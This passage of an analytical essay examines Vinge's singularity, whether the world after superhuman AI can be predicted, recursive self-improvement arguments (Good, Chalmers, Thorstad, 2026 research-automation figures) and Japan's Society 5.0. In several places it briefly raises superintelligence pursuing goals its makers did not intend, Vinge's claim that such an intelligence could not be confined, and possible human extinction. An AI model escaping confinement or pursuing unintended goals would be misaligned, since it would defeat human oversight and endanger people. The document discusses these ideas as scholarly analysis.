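Vinge was willing to predict when the limit would arrive, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for three decades, and the deadline in "within thirty years" moves later each time the claim is repeated. The estimate rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, but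 a minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people believed. If so, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. Vinge accepted that the singularity might then never happen, and in that case he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s.

Giving a date is consistent with his argument, because people still produce the trends that precede the event. But he also thought the decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it, who might believe they were only adjusting some settings.

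### Total ignorance

"We cannot predict" might mean that people can know nothing about the world after the singularity. It might mean that they can predict what a superhuman mind will achieve but not the actions it will take. Or it might mean that forecasts stay reliable for a shorter and shorter time.

According to LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis*, only an equal mind could always predict what a superintelligence would do. This argument rules out predicting everything, but it doesn't show that we would be totally ignorant. Most people, for example, know roughly when their neighbours will leave for work, even though they can't always predict what their neighbours will do.

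Critics raised objections of this kind with Vinge in 1998. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did. Vinge replied, and a two-week open debate followed in September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

Bostrom pointed out that the claim of total ignorance is a strong one, because it means that people know little about the world after the singularity and could never learn more in advance. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the transition go well, because nobody could tell whether an action today would make the result better or worse. He thought it fairly safe to predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if there were several competing ones, people could use economics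 to predict part of their behaviour. The first prediction depends on a superintelligence wanting to expand, which is open to doubt. Still, a forecast only has to be somewhat better than a blind guess to refute the claim that people can know nothing.

Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison, in which superhuman minds are as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have a general language that can describe many kinds of mind, including more capable ones. A group of people can also understand things too complicated for any one member. Hanson expected our ability to predict the future to decline gradually the further ahead we look, as it always has, rather than stop at some point. His argument works better for predicting a mind's general character than its ideas, since someone can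 know what mathematicians do and still be unable to guess their next theorem.

In a message of 16 September, Vinge softened his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson had already written that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that it was hard to object much to the milder phrase. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge said that he still intuitively favoured the strong claim but found the more moderate view increasingly plausible. He added that if the transition turned out to be slow, thinking about what superhuman minds would be like was a matter of life and death.

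His earlier wording was not always absolute either. Another version of the 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, refers to "our old models", and the passage about Campbell's letter says "new models must be applied". Under either wording, somebody might still find models that work. The milder claim is easier to defend but harder to test, because "less understandable" is a matter of degree and already applies to microchips, which most people understand less well than their great-grandparents understood steam engines.

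### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky argues that we can be confident about the result of an intelligent agent's actions without knowing what those actions will be. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines watching Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, play a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for either. He still expects Kasparov to win, because his belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about how the game will end.

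His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the friend's turns, but he knows the car will end up at the airport. He can predict this without a map or even the starting address, as long as he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the streets.

The LessWrong article on Vingean uncertainty compares the chess computer Deep Blue with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to the probabilities you gave for Deep Blue. Your forecast for each turn is the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If a move looks bad to you, it is probably a blunder when RandomBlue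 makes it, but when Deep Blue makes it you have probably missed something. You expect to lose to Deep Blue because you know that it selects moves that tend to win, even though you can't predict which moves those will be.

On this view, Vinge was right that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent mind will come up with. The exceptions are situations so simple that people already know the best action, as in noughts and crosses. But it doesn't follow that the future as a whole is unpredictable. Greater intelligence can even make the future easier to predict, since a stronger player wins more reliably.

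Such a prediction depends on knowing the goal. People knew Deep Blue's goal because its programmers built it to win at chess, and the rules define winning. A superhuman mind might have goals that its makers did not intend or could not identify. Bostrom argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would keep the values its creators gave it unless they made a serious mistake, so one could forecast the broad result by asking who would build it and what they valued. The possibility of a serious mistake is a large exception, and Bostrom admitted that even knowing the goal might not be enough. For example, people might have no idea how a superintelligence would arrange matter to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible.

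Some predictions need less information about goals. An example from LessWrong is finding a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for, because energy is useful for almost any purpose. But this is a prediction about means, and people who wonder whether they will live well after the singularity want to know about ends. The chess example also has only one superior player. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, a spectator can only guess who will win, and a world with several superhuman minds that want different things might be similarly hard to predict.

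### Forecasts that go out of date sooner

People might also gradually lose their ability to predict, as faster change makes each forecast obsolete sooner. Suppose forecasts about some subject stay reliable until K years' worth of change at the normal pace has happened. If progress speeds up by a factor of s, they stay reliable for K/s years. If the singularity occurs when K/s falls below a human reference time of R years, this definition has the same form as a timescale definition, with the "stated amount of change" now being the amount that makes a forecast useless.

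The table assumes that K is 20 years.

| Pace of change | How long a forecast stays reliable | A plan that now outlasts the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 years | A 25-year mortgage |
| 4 times normal | 5 years | A child's schooling |
| 10 times normal | 2 years | A four-year term of government |
| 100 times normal | about 10 weeks | An annual budget |

Like other timescale definitions, this one yields a series of thresholds rather than a single singularity. It also needs a standard for "reliable". A reasonable one is that a forecast should be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that next year's change will equal this year's.

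The calculation assumes that every year's worth of change is equally surprising, which is not always true. Kurzweil's smooth curves describe change that is very fast but predictable, while a war can upset forecasts in a decade when technology hardly changes. K also varies with the subject. The philosopher Max More argued in the 1998 discussion that a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations, so he expected a surge of progress but no discontinuity. If he was right, forecasts about software might hold for months, while forecasts about housing or constitutional law might hold for decades.

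Vinge noticed something like this shortening in his own work. When he began writing, an original idea could take decades to enter the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, which is about thirteen times faster if "decades" means twenty years. But how fast ideas spread is only indirectly related to how far ahead people can predict. Vinge also joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

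The span over which forecasts hold can shrink without change speeding up. If some event in 2030 made every existing model useless, forecasts made in 2020 would hold for ten years and those made in 2029 for only one, even if nothing unusual happened in between. After a single break like this, people could study the new conditions and learn to forecast again, whereas continued acceleration would keep shortening the span.

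### How far the black hole helps

"The event horizon" would be a more accurate name than "the singularity" for the limit that Vinge and Eden describe, because a black hole's horizon lies some distance from its singularity.

The comparison with a black hole has a more serious fault. The size of a black hole's horizon depends on the hole. A non-rotating black hole has a horizon of radius 2GM/c², where M is its mass, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. This gives about 3 kilometres for a black hole with the mass of the sun and 30 kilometres for one ten times as heavy. The formula doesn't include the observer, so the horizon is the same for everyone outside the hole, however much they know.

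How far into the future someone can predict depends on the observer. Meteorologists with satellites and fast computers can forecast the weather further ahead than their predecessors could, although the atmosphere is no simpler. In the 1998 discussion, the writer Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "concept horizon" because it implies an observer, and he thought most people had already reached theirs. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, gave the example of isolated hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society. The future becomes incomprehensible to them, while the newcomers see nothing strange.

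Vinge's theory implies that the limit of prediction depends on the intelligence of the person predicting. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence are improving a person's brain and linking a person closely with a computer. Someone enhanced in either way would be able to foresee more than before, so the same event could be a limit to prediction for unenhanced people but not for them.

Bostrom used the analogy differently in 2026, after Altman and others had announced that the singularity had arrived. He suggested that it might be impossible to know exactly when humanity had crossed into it. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he told Business Insider that someone who falls into a black hole will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off forever from the rest of the universe, yet to that person "everything still seems the same as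 before".

The remark is physically correct for a large black hole, but it fits a point of no return much better than a limit on prediction. People could lose the ability to turn back without noticing, but they would soon notice if they could no longer predict, because budgets, insurance premiums and delivery dates would start to go wrong. The ordinariness of life in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out that humanity has passed a point of no return, though it is some evidence that everyday forecasts still work. The remark isn't evidence that humanity has passed such a point either, since everything would seem the same before the horizon.

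### Confident forecasts about life afterwards

People who speak of the singularity often predict what comes next, such as the end of disease or the end of humanity. Anyone who believes that nothing can be known about what follows the singularity has to give up both the optimistic and the pessimistic predictions.

Vinge did not follow this rule himself. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he predicts that the human era will end shortly after superhuman intelligence appears. Later in the essay, he argues that nobody could confine such an intelligence, that humans might go extinct, and that machines of human ability would still have work to do in a world run by more capable ones. He supports these claims with analogies, such as how people treat animals, and with arguments about competition. His reasoning may be good, but it applies our models beyond the point where he said we must discard them.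 The milder wording of 1998 removes the contradiction but makes the singularity less of a barrier to prediction.

If only the actions of superhuman minds are unpredictable, confident forecasts are possible, but they need a premise about goals. "Superintelligence will cure ageing" follows from its ability only if it also tries to cure ageing, or obeys people who ask it to. This premise is easy to overlook, as Yudkowsky's contribution to the 1998 discussion shows. He said that one could not even sensibly ask, on present assumptions, what life would be like after the singularity. Yet in the same piece he said that the singularity would be a good thing, because superintelligent beings would be better at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. That forecast assumes what the superintelligent beings' goals would be, whereas a spectator in his later chess example would have to know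 the player's goal beforehand.

If the singularity only shortens the period over which forecasts are reliable, how far ahead a forecast looks matters most. Someone could predict the first months after a transition and, without contradiction, decline to predict the following century. The least credible forecasts would be detailed pictures of daily life fifty years after the singularity, which popular books on the subject tend to offer.

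### What a failed forecast shows

Forecasts about AI have a poor record, but this does not show that the prediction horizon is near. In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, because progress was harder than he expected. His mistake cannot be an effect of the kind Vinge described, since there were no superhuman minds in the twentieth century whose plans he could have failed to foresee.

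Large prediction errors have ordinary causes in other fields too. When von Foerster's population curve failed, demographers could explain why and build better models, as we would expect if the curve was wrong but the future was still predictable.

The pattern of the errors matters more than their size. Suppose forecasters expect AI systems to score 40 per cent on a test a year later, and the systems score 70. If the forecasts are also 30 points too low in each of the next two years, anyone can improve on them by adding 30 points. A steady bias like this means that forecasters are slow to learn. A prediction horizon would require errors so irregular that no method could do better than a simple rule.

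Changes in the expected date of human-level AI are even harder to interpret. A forecaster who moves the date from 2050 to 2035 has usually learned something, and the new forecast may be more accurate. But Vinge's claim concerns what people can know about the world after human-level AI arrives, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of the arrival date would neither support nor refute it.

Some long-range forecasts about AI have been fairly accurate. In 1998, Vinge suggested that if the singularity was coming, engineers would begin to abandon fully deterministic programs when building very powerful systems, and that within ten or fifteen years biology might provide the best words for describing such systems. That is a fair description of the large neural networks that came to dominate AI research in the 2010s, which engineers train on examples instead of programming step by step. One success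 proves little, especially when the prediction is this loose, but an assessment of past forecasts should include the successes as well as the failures.

Before superhuman minds exist, researchers can hardly test a claim about the world after them, but they can test whether forecasts are going out of date sooner. They would need to ask the same kinds of question every year, about events one, two, five and ten years ahead, and compare the accuracy of the answers with that of a simple extrapolation of past trends. If good forecasters could once beat the extrapolation five years ahead but later only one year ahead, the span of reliable prediction would have shrunk. The questions would have to cover hospitals, wages and elections as well as AI, because one field can become hard to forecast while the rest of life stays as predictable as before.

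## Does the singularity require machines that improve themselves?

Some definitions of the singularity require self-improving machines, while others do not mention them. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that the "core sense" of the word is an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines. Whether this process would speed up or die out depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

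### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The argument takes up one paragraph of a paper of more than fifty pages, much of it about how the brain might represent meaning and memory.

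Good defines a machine that is a better designer than any person, but his argument requires one that can design something better than itself. Chalmers supplies the missing step. If people built the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can build. Since it is a better designer than people are, it can build a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it builds.

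This gives a series of ever better machines, but not necessarily an explosion. Suppose the machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 2. Good also assumes that a machine able to design a successor would do so, although its owners might forbid it.

### The assumption that Chalmers made explicit

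Chalmers divides the argument into three steps: people will build human-level AI, this will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that will lead to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

He supports the first step partly by noting that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan should be able to do it faster. The second step requires a method that people can extend. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Programmers, by contrast, can usually improve a learning program after it first works.

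The third step is Good's argument, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, it can build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. The thesis therefore has to hold only until machines reach whatever level counts as superintelligence.

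Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious reason why the thesis might fail. In his example, a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains compound to a total of no more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. If the gains shrink more slowly, from 10 per cent to a half of that, then a third, a quarter and so on, intelligence rises without limit, but a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion generations.

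These percentages assume that intelligence has a natural scale, which is doubtful. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepts that his argument fails on some scales and restricts it to those that fit our intuitions.

He also offers a version that doesn't require general intelligence. Suppose some narrower ability, such as programming, improves itself in the required way, so that programs write better programs. An explosion in programming would matter to the rest of us if large enough gains in it also produced gains in something we care about, such as science. This is more plausible for science than for wisdom or happiness.

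### How long each generation takes

The speed of improvement depends on how much each generation gains and on how long each generation takes, particularly relative to the one before.

Chalmers supposes that a machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first successor would take two calendar years to design, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years, so infinitely many generations would fit into that time, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level.

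For any ratio r below 1, the total is 2/(1 − r) years. If r is 1, every generation takes two years, and growth is steady and exponential rather than explosive. The table assumes a 10 per cent gain per generation, so 49 generations bring a hundredfold increase.

| Length of each generation compared with the last | Time for 10 generations | Time for a hundredfold increase | Time for infinitely many generations |
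|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long | just under 4 years | just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 10% shorter | 13 years | 19.9 years | 20 years |
| The same | 20 years | 98 years | never |
| 10% longer | 32 years | about 2,100 years | never |

An explosion to infinity requires both sustained gains in intelligence and ever shorter generations. If each generation takes half as long as the last but also brings half the gain, infinitely many generations pass in four years and the machines end up only 21 per cent more intelligent. Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion and says that either could happen without the other. He also accepts that the laws of physics would stop both before they reached infinity.

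Real research includes work that does not speed up when the researcher thinks faster. Suppose that the first generation spends 1.8 of its two years thinking and the other 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, on experiments. If thinking time halves with each generation but the experiments always take ten weeks, the second generation takes 55 per cent as long as the first. After a dozen generations, nearly all the time goes on experiments, and each generation takes practically as long as the one before. Intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling about every year and a half, and a hundredfold increase takes 13 years instead of four.

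Computing can be a tighter limit. If each generation's experiments need 20 per cent more computing than the last, and nobody adds computers or makes the experiments more efficient, the experiments take 20 per cent longer each time. The ratio of each generation's length to the previous one's eventually rises to 1.2, and progress slows however fast the machines think.

Diminishing returns also raise the ratio of each generation's length to the previous one's, but not necessarily above 1. Suppose each gain of 10 per cent takes 50 per cent more work than the one before, and the machines work twice as fast each time. Each generation then takes three-quarters as long as the last, and if the first takes two years, infinitely many generations fit into eight years. If each gain instead takes three times as much work as the one before, every generation is longer than the last and the process slows.

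*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore separates the work each gain takes from the time it takes. It counts a series of systems as recursively self-improving only if each one helps build a successor that needs less work for the next similar-sized gain, or that gains more from the same resources. The eight-year example would apparently fail this test because every gain takes more work than the last, even though progress keeps getting faster.

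### Thorstad's doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks that proponents of the hypothesis have not come close to justifying the growth they predict. He grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but asks why their intelligence should then keep growing at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. In one model of Bostrom's, for instance, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen. Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence.

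Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the shallow, gullible fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the progress they got from a given amount of research fell by a factor of eighteen. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that using machines as researchers would not remove the problem, because the ideas left to find would still be the harder ones.

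He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

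Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by noting that the small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains will continue through a long series of machines. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer, and his early machines could not design anything.

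The criticism of the Turing example seems decisive. The argument that ideas get harder to find is much weaker, because an explosion depends on whether machines get better at research faster than research gets harder. Thorstad says his claim concerns what a fixed amount of research can achieve, but in an intelligence explosion each generation of machines would do more research than the last.

His own example of computer chips suggests how large the effect might be. The research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold over 43 years. With a doubling every two years, each one took about 14 per cent more research than the last. If the chips had been doing the research, and their ability to do it had doubled each time their transistor count did, each doubling would have taken only 57 per cent as long as the one before. Finite-time growth models give a similar result, in which harder discoveries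 delay an explosion but do not prevent it.

This reply does not answer Thorstad's other argument, that research ability might rise by much less than transistor counts do. If it rose by less than 14 per cent with each doubling of the transistor count, the chips in the example would fall behind. The linear gains he cites do not settle this, because whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is also exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither scale measures how much more research a better system can do, which is what matters for this argument.

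Bottlenecks are probably Thorstad's strongest point against the extreme scenarios. For an intelligence explosion to take only days, every slow step would have to speed up at once, including making chips and building power stations. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do. Most of Thorstad's objections don't defeat this weaker claim, and Chalmers's argument requires little more, since he allows decades for the last step.

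### The loop in 2026

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors, and researchers have begun to measure the effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that recursive improvement can happen through a loop of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, not only through one program that rewrites its own code. The improvements from one cycle must help produce those of the next. An increase in AI's share of the work does not by itself demonstrate such a loop.

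Most of the available figures describe that share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then used chatbots to write short pieces of it, and by 2025 had agents that could write entire files. The company also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August.

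In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and an AI system can lead a project without finishing it any sooner. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. A paper by more than 20 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame covered in the same month, mentions tentative extrapolations on which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

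In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the more useful question of how much a slight increase in AI's capability would increase the capability of the next generation. They call acceleration in AI progress self-sustaining if it would continue even with a fixed number of human researchers and computers. On their account, Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because machines could do all the research without producing this acceleration if returns diminished quickly enough.

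Their estimate follows the loop from algorithms to AI capabilities, then to research and back to algorithms:

1. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so that a given level of capability needs only a third as much computing to reach.
2. A threefold gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems.
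3. Research effort has also been growing about threefold a year. To keep up the pace without outside help, those seven points would have to make research about three times as productive.

That comes to roughly 15 per cent more research per point. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 said Claude had made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

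The researchers describe the estimate as very rough, and changing the inputs could raise or lower it. Engineers reported the fourfold gain themselves, and the researchers think it is very likely too high. The gain also applies to people's work, while AI companies spend much of their research money on computing. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, as one estimate they cite suggests, making labour four times as productive raises total research by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

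However, 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the benefits probably arrived late. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, it was 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold may also be too high. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the reported 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again.

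The 2026 figures therefore suggest that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but they don't rule out that it was. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and by testing how much more research their teams complete with a newer model than with an older one.

Some direct evidence comes from a contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. With 82 improvements, contestants had made the training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000, and that the models made only small contributions. Many observers think AI picks only the low-hanging fruit, and Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare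 such agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Such a robot saves a great deal of labour in a fresh orchard but very little in one that people have already picked over. Because the NanoGPT training was already highly optimised, the contest probably understates what the agents can do on newer problems.

### Explosions without rapid change, and rapid change without explosions

On a timescale definition, the singularity does not require machines that improve themselves. Suppose that human engineers build AI systems as good as a competent laboratory scientist, and that neither the engineers nor the systems ever design better ones. If companies ran a hundred million copies, medicine and materials science might advance ten times as fast, making a century of progress in a decade.

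Acceleration could also sustain itself through economic growth, as in Kendiukhov's model, where AI and the economy enlarge each other. Cunningham and colleagues note that such a loop can run inside a single company, whose revenue pays for the computers that train better AI. Human researchers could supply every new idea in this loop. If they did, how fast life changed would have little to do with whether AI had learned to improve itself, which the University of Sydney's article treats as a test of the singularity.

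An "intelligence explosion" can also require faster growth than a timescale definition of the singularity does. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold, and that exponential growth is often too slow for what writers mean by an intelligence explosion. But twenty years is less than a generation, so someone who measured change against a generation could reasonably call that increase a singularity.

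An explosion might also have little effect outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Computers can easily check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI might improve very quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at messier work such as running a hospital. Chalmers raised this concern when he asked which other abilities would improve along with programming.

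Even within the laboratory, the acceleration might be brief, because slow tasks can hold back research just as they hold back the economy. If two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, the total computing needed can fall by at most half until somebody improves the other.

Finally, self-improvement can be slow. Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and that the first design takes ten years and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many generations would fit into a century, which meets the mathematical condition for an explosion. But the first forty years would produce only four successors, the last of them 46 per cent more intelligent than the first machine.

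## What is Society 5.0, and how does it tie technology to human values?

With Society 5.0, the Japanese government started with the kind of society it wanted and asked how technology could help create it, whereas most accounts of the singularity start with technology and then discuss its effects on people.

The cabinet adopted the idea on 22 January 2016 in the 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan, one of a series of five-year research policy plans. The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0* gives the plan's definition, a "human-centered society" that reconciles economic development with solving social problems by closely integrating cyberspace (data and computer networks) with physical space.

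Society 5.0 is so numbered because it follows hunting (Society 1.0), farming (2.0), industry (3.0) and information (4.0). The science ministry, MEXT (2023), attributes farming society to the spread of agriculture, industrial society to the steam engine and other inventions, and information society to advances in computing and communications. In a 2017 interview with Hitachi, Yuko Harayama of the government's science council described Society 5.0 as an information society built on Society 4.0, which makes it sound more like an extension of the present than a break with it.

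The 5th Plan also uses the phrase "super smart society", which MEXT (2017) describes as a society that supplies what each person needs, exactly when they need it and "in just the right amount", and in which people can overcome differences of age, gender, region and language. Keidanren, Japan's leading business federation, objects in *Society 5.0* (2018) that "super smart" reflects only one aspect of the idea. Keidanren has a stake in the name "Society 5.0" because the business members of the government's science council proposed it.

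### How the system would work

Sensors collect data about the physical world, such as traffic, weather or a patient's blood pressure. MEXT's *Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023) describes how these data accumulate in cyberspace, for example on supercomputers. AI systems then analyse them, and the results return to the physical world as advice, changes in a service or instructions to a machine.

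The information society already collects and analyses data, but Keidanren points out that its new services have mainly used data that originate online. A shop's website records what customers click on, for instance, but not how long they wait for a bus to the shop. Cheap sensors would turn almost any activity into data, and AI systems could use robots and self-driving vehicles to act on the results.

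The Cabinet Office adds that every element of society will have a "digital twin", a computer model that stays up to date with data from the real thing. Planners would redesign a city or a business in the model and then make the changes in the real world.

Care for older people in remote areas shows how the steps fit together. Keidanren expects self-driving vehicles to take people who can no longer drive to shops and hospitals, and AI to support medical care at a distance. For example, an 82-year-old woman in a mountain village with no bus might measure her blood pressure at home and answer a program's questions about her symptoms. An AI system would compare her answers and readings with other data and produce a preliminary assessment. She would discuss it with a doctor by video, and if she needed treatment, they would choose a hospital with the system's help. A self-driving vehicle would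 then take her there.

The digital twin would help the town plan the vehicle service. Suppose that ten residents share one vehicle, and that planners test two timetables in the model. With the "central" timetable, nine people wait 10 minutes each and the tenth, who lives furthest away, waits 100 minutes, so the average wait is 19 minutes. With the "equal" timetable, everyone waits 25 minutes. A program will select the central timetable if it is set to minimise the average wait, and the equal one if it is set to minimise the longest wait.

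More data would make the waiting time estimates more accurate, but it wouldn't settle which timetable is better. Somebody has to decide how much the tenth resident's 100 minutes matter, and that decision brings human values into the system.

### Where the values come from

The 5th Plan makes "human-centred" an aim, but a planner cannot use the term to choose between the two timetables, since both serve human beings. The government has since tried to make the term more specific.

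In March 2019 Japan's government adopted the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which rest on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Two of the seven principles are that AI should serve people and respect their rights, and that people should have the education to use it. The other five cover privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and, as a single principle, fairness, accountability and transparency. The principles rule out secretly selling a patient's medical data, for example, but they can also conflict. Tracking everyone's location would help a vehicle service avoid wasted journeys, but it would also reveal who visited whom.

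According to the Cabinet Office, the 6th Plan of March 2021 defines the aim more fully, as a society that is sustainable, safe, and resilient against threats and uncertainty, and where individuals can achieve "diverse well-being". A Japanese summary of the plan on the agriculture ministry's website, *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画（概要）*, places quality of life alongside economic prosperity. Its examples include education that develops everyone's abilities, varied ways of working, and the chance to take part in society throughout a hundred-year life.

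Well-being is a better guide for the vehicle service than efficiency alone, because it includes journeys that a medical system would ignore. *In the Era of a Great Once-in-a-Century Transformation* (2017), an article in a Keidanren journal, cites seven things that affect happiness according to the economist Richard Layard: health, work, money, family, friends and community, freedom, and personal values. By this list, a trip to see a friend could count as much as a trip to the doctor. Constant monitoring, however, could improve the woman's health but reduce her freedom. The word "diverse" implies that she and her neighbour may weigh these differently, so no single formula would suit both.

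The Cabinet Office therefore wants individuals to play "a central role in decision-making". It also calls for "convergence knowledge" (*sogo-chi*), which combines the natural sciences with the humanities and social sciences, partly to deal with the ethical, legal and social effects of new technology. A philosopher or sociologist could help the town's residents understand their options. Residents who still disagreed about the timetable would have to settle it through ordinary politics, because neither convergence knowledge nor the seven principles includes a procedure for doing so.

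Keidanren expresses its values as five "liberations" from the focus on efficiency, the suppression of individuality, disparity, anxiety, and limits on resources and the environment. It says, for example, that wealth and information will not be concentrated in a few hands. Yet it reports that concentration increased in the information society and that digital technology could increase it again. Because the technology could either reduce or increase concentration, the promise depends on policies such as rules on who owns data.

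### Stages as goals and stages as forecasts

Keidanren denies that it is predicting the future. It writes that people should help lead the change instead of trying to foresee it, and concludes that Society 5.0 is "not something to come, but something to co-create". In the introduction to the same report, however, it calls Society 5.0 "inevitable". The two statements are partly compatible if digital technology will keep spreading whatever anyone does, while people choose what kind of society to build with it. But then only the spread of the technology is inevitable, because Society 5.0 also includes that choice.

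The sequence of stages makes the proposal look more inevitable than it is, because it presents a government policy as the next item in a list of historical facts. The dates strengthen this impression because the stages get shorter. Keidanren dates the start of farming society to about 13,000 BC, industrial society to the end of the eighteenth century, information society to the second half of the twentieth, and Society 5.0 to the twenty-first. If the last three stages began in 1790, 1975 and 2016, farming society lasted about 14,800 years, industrial society 185 years and information society 41 years.

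If the list were treated as a forecast, with the stages continuing to shrink by the same factor, infinitely many more stages would fit in before 2028. The drop from 185 years to 41 is a factor of about 4.5, so the next stage would last about nine years and the one after that about two. The table repeats the calculation with different starting dates for information society, all in the second half of the twentieth century.

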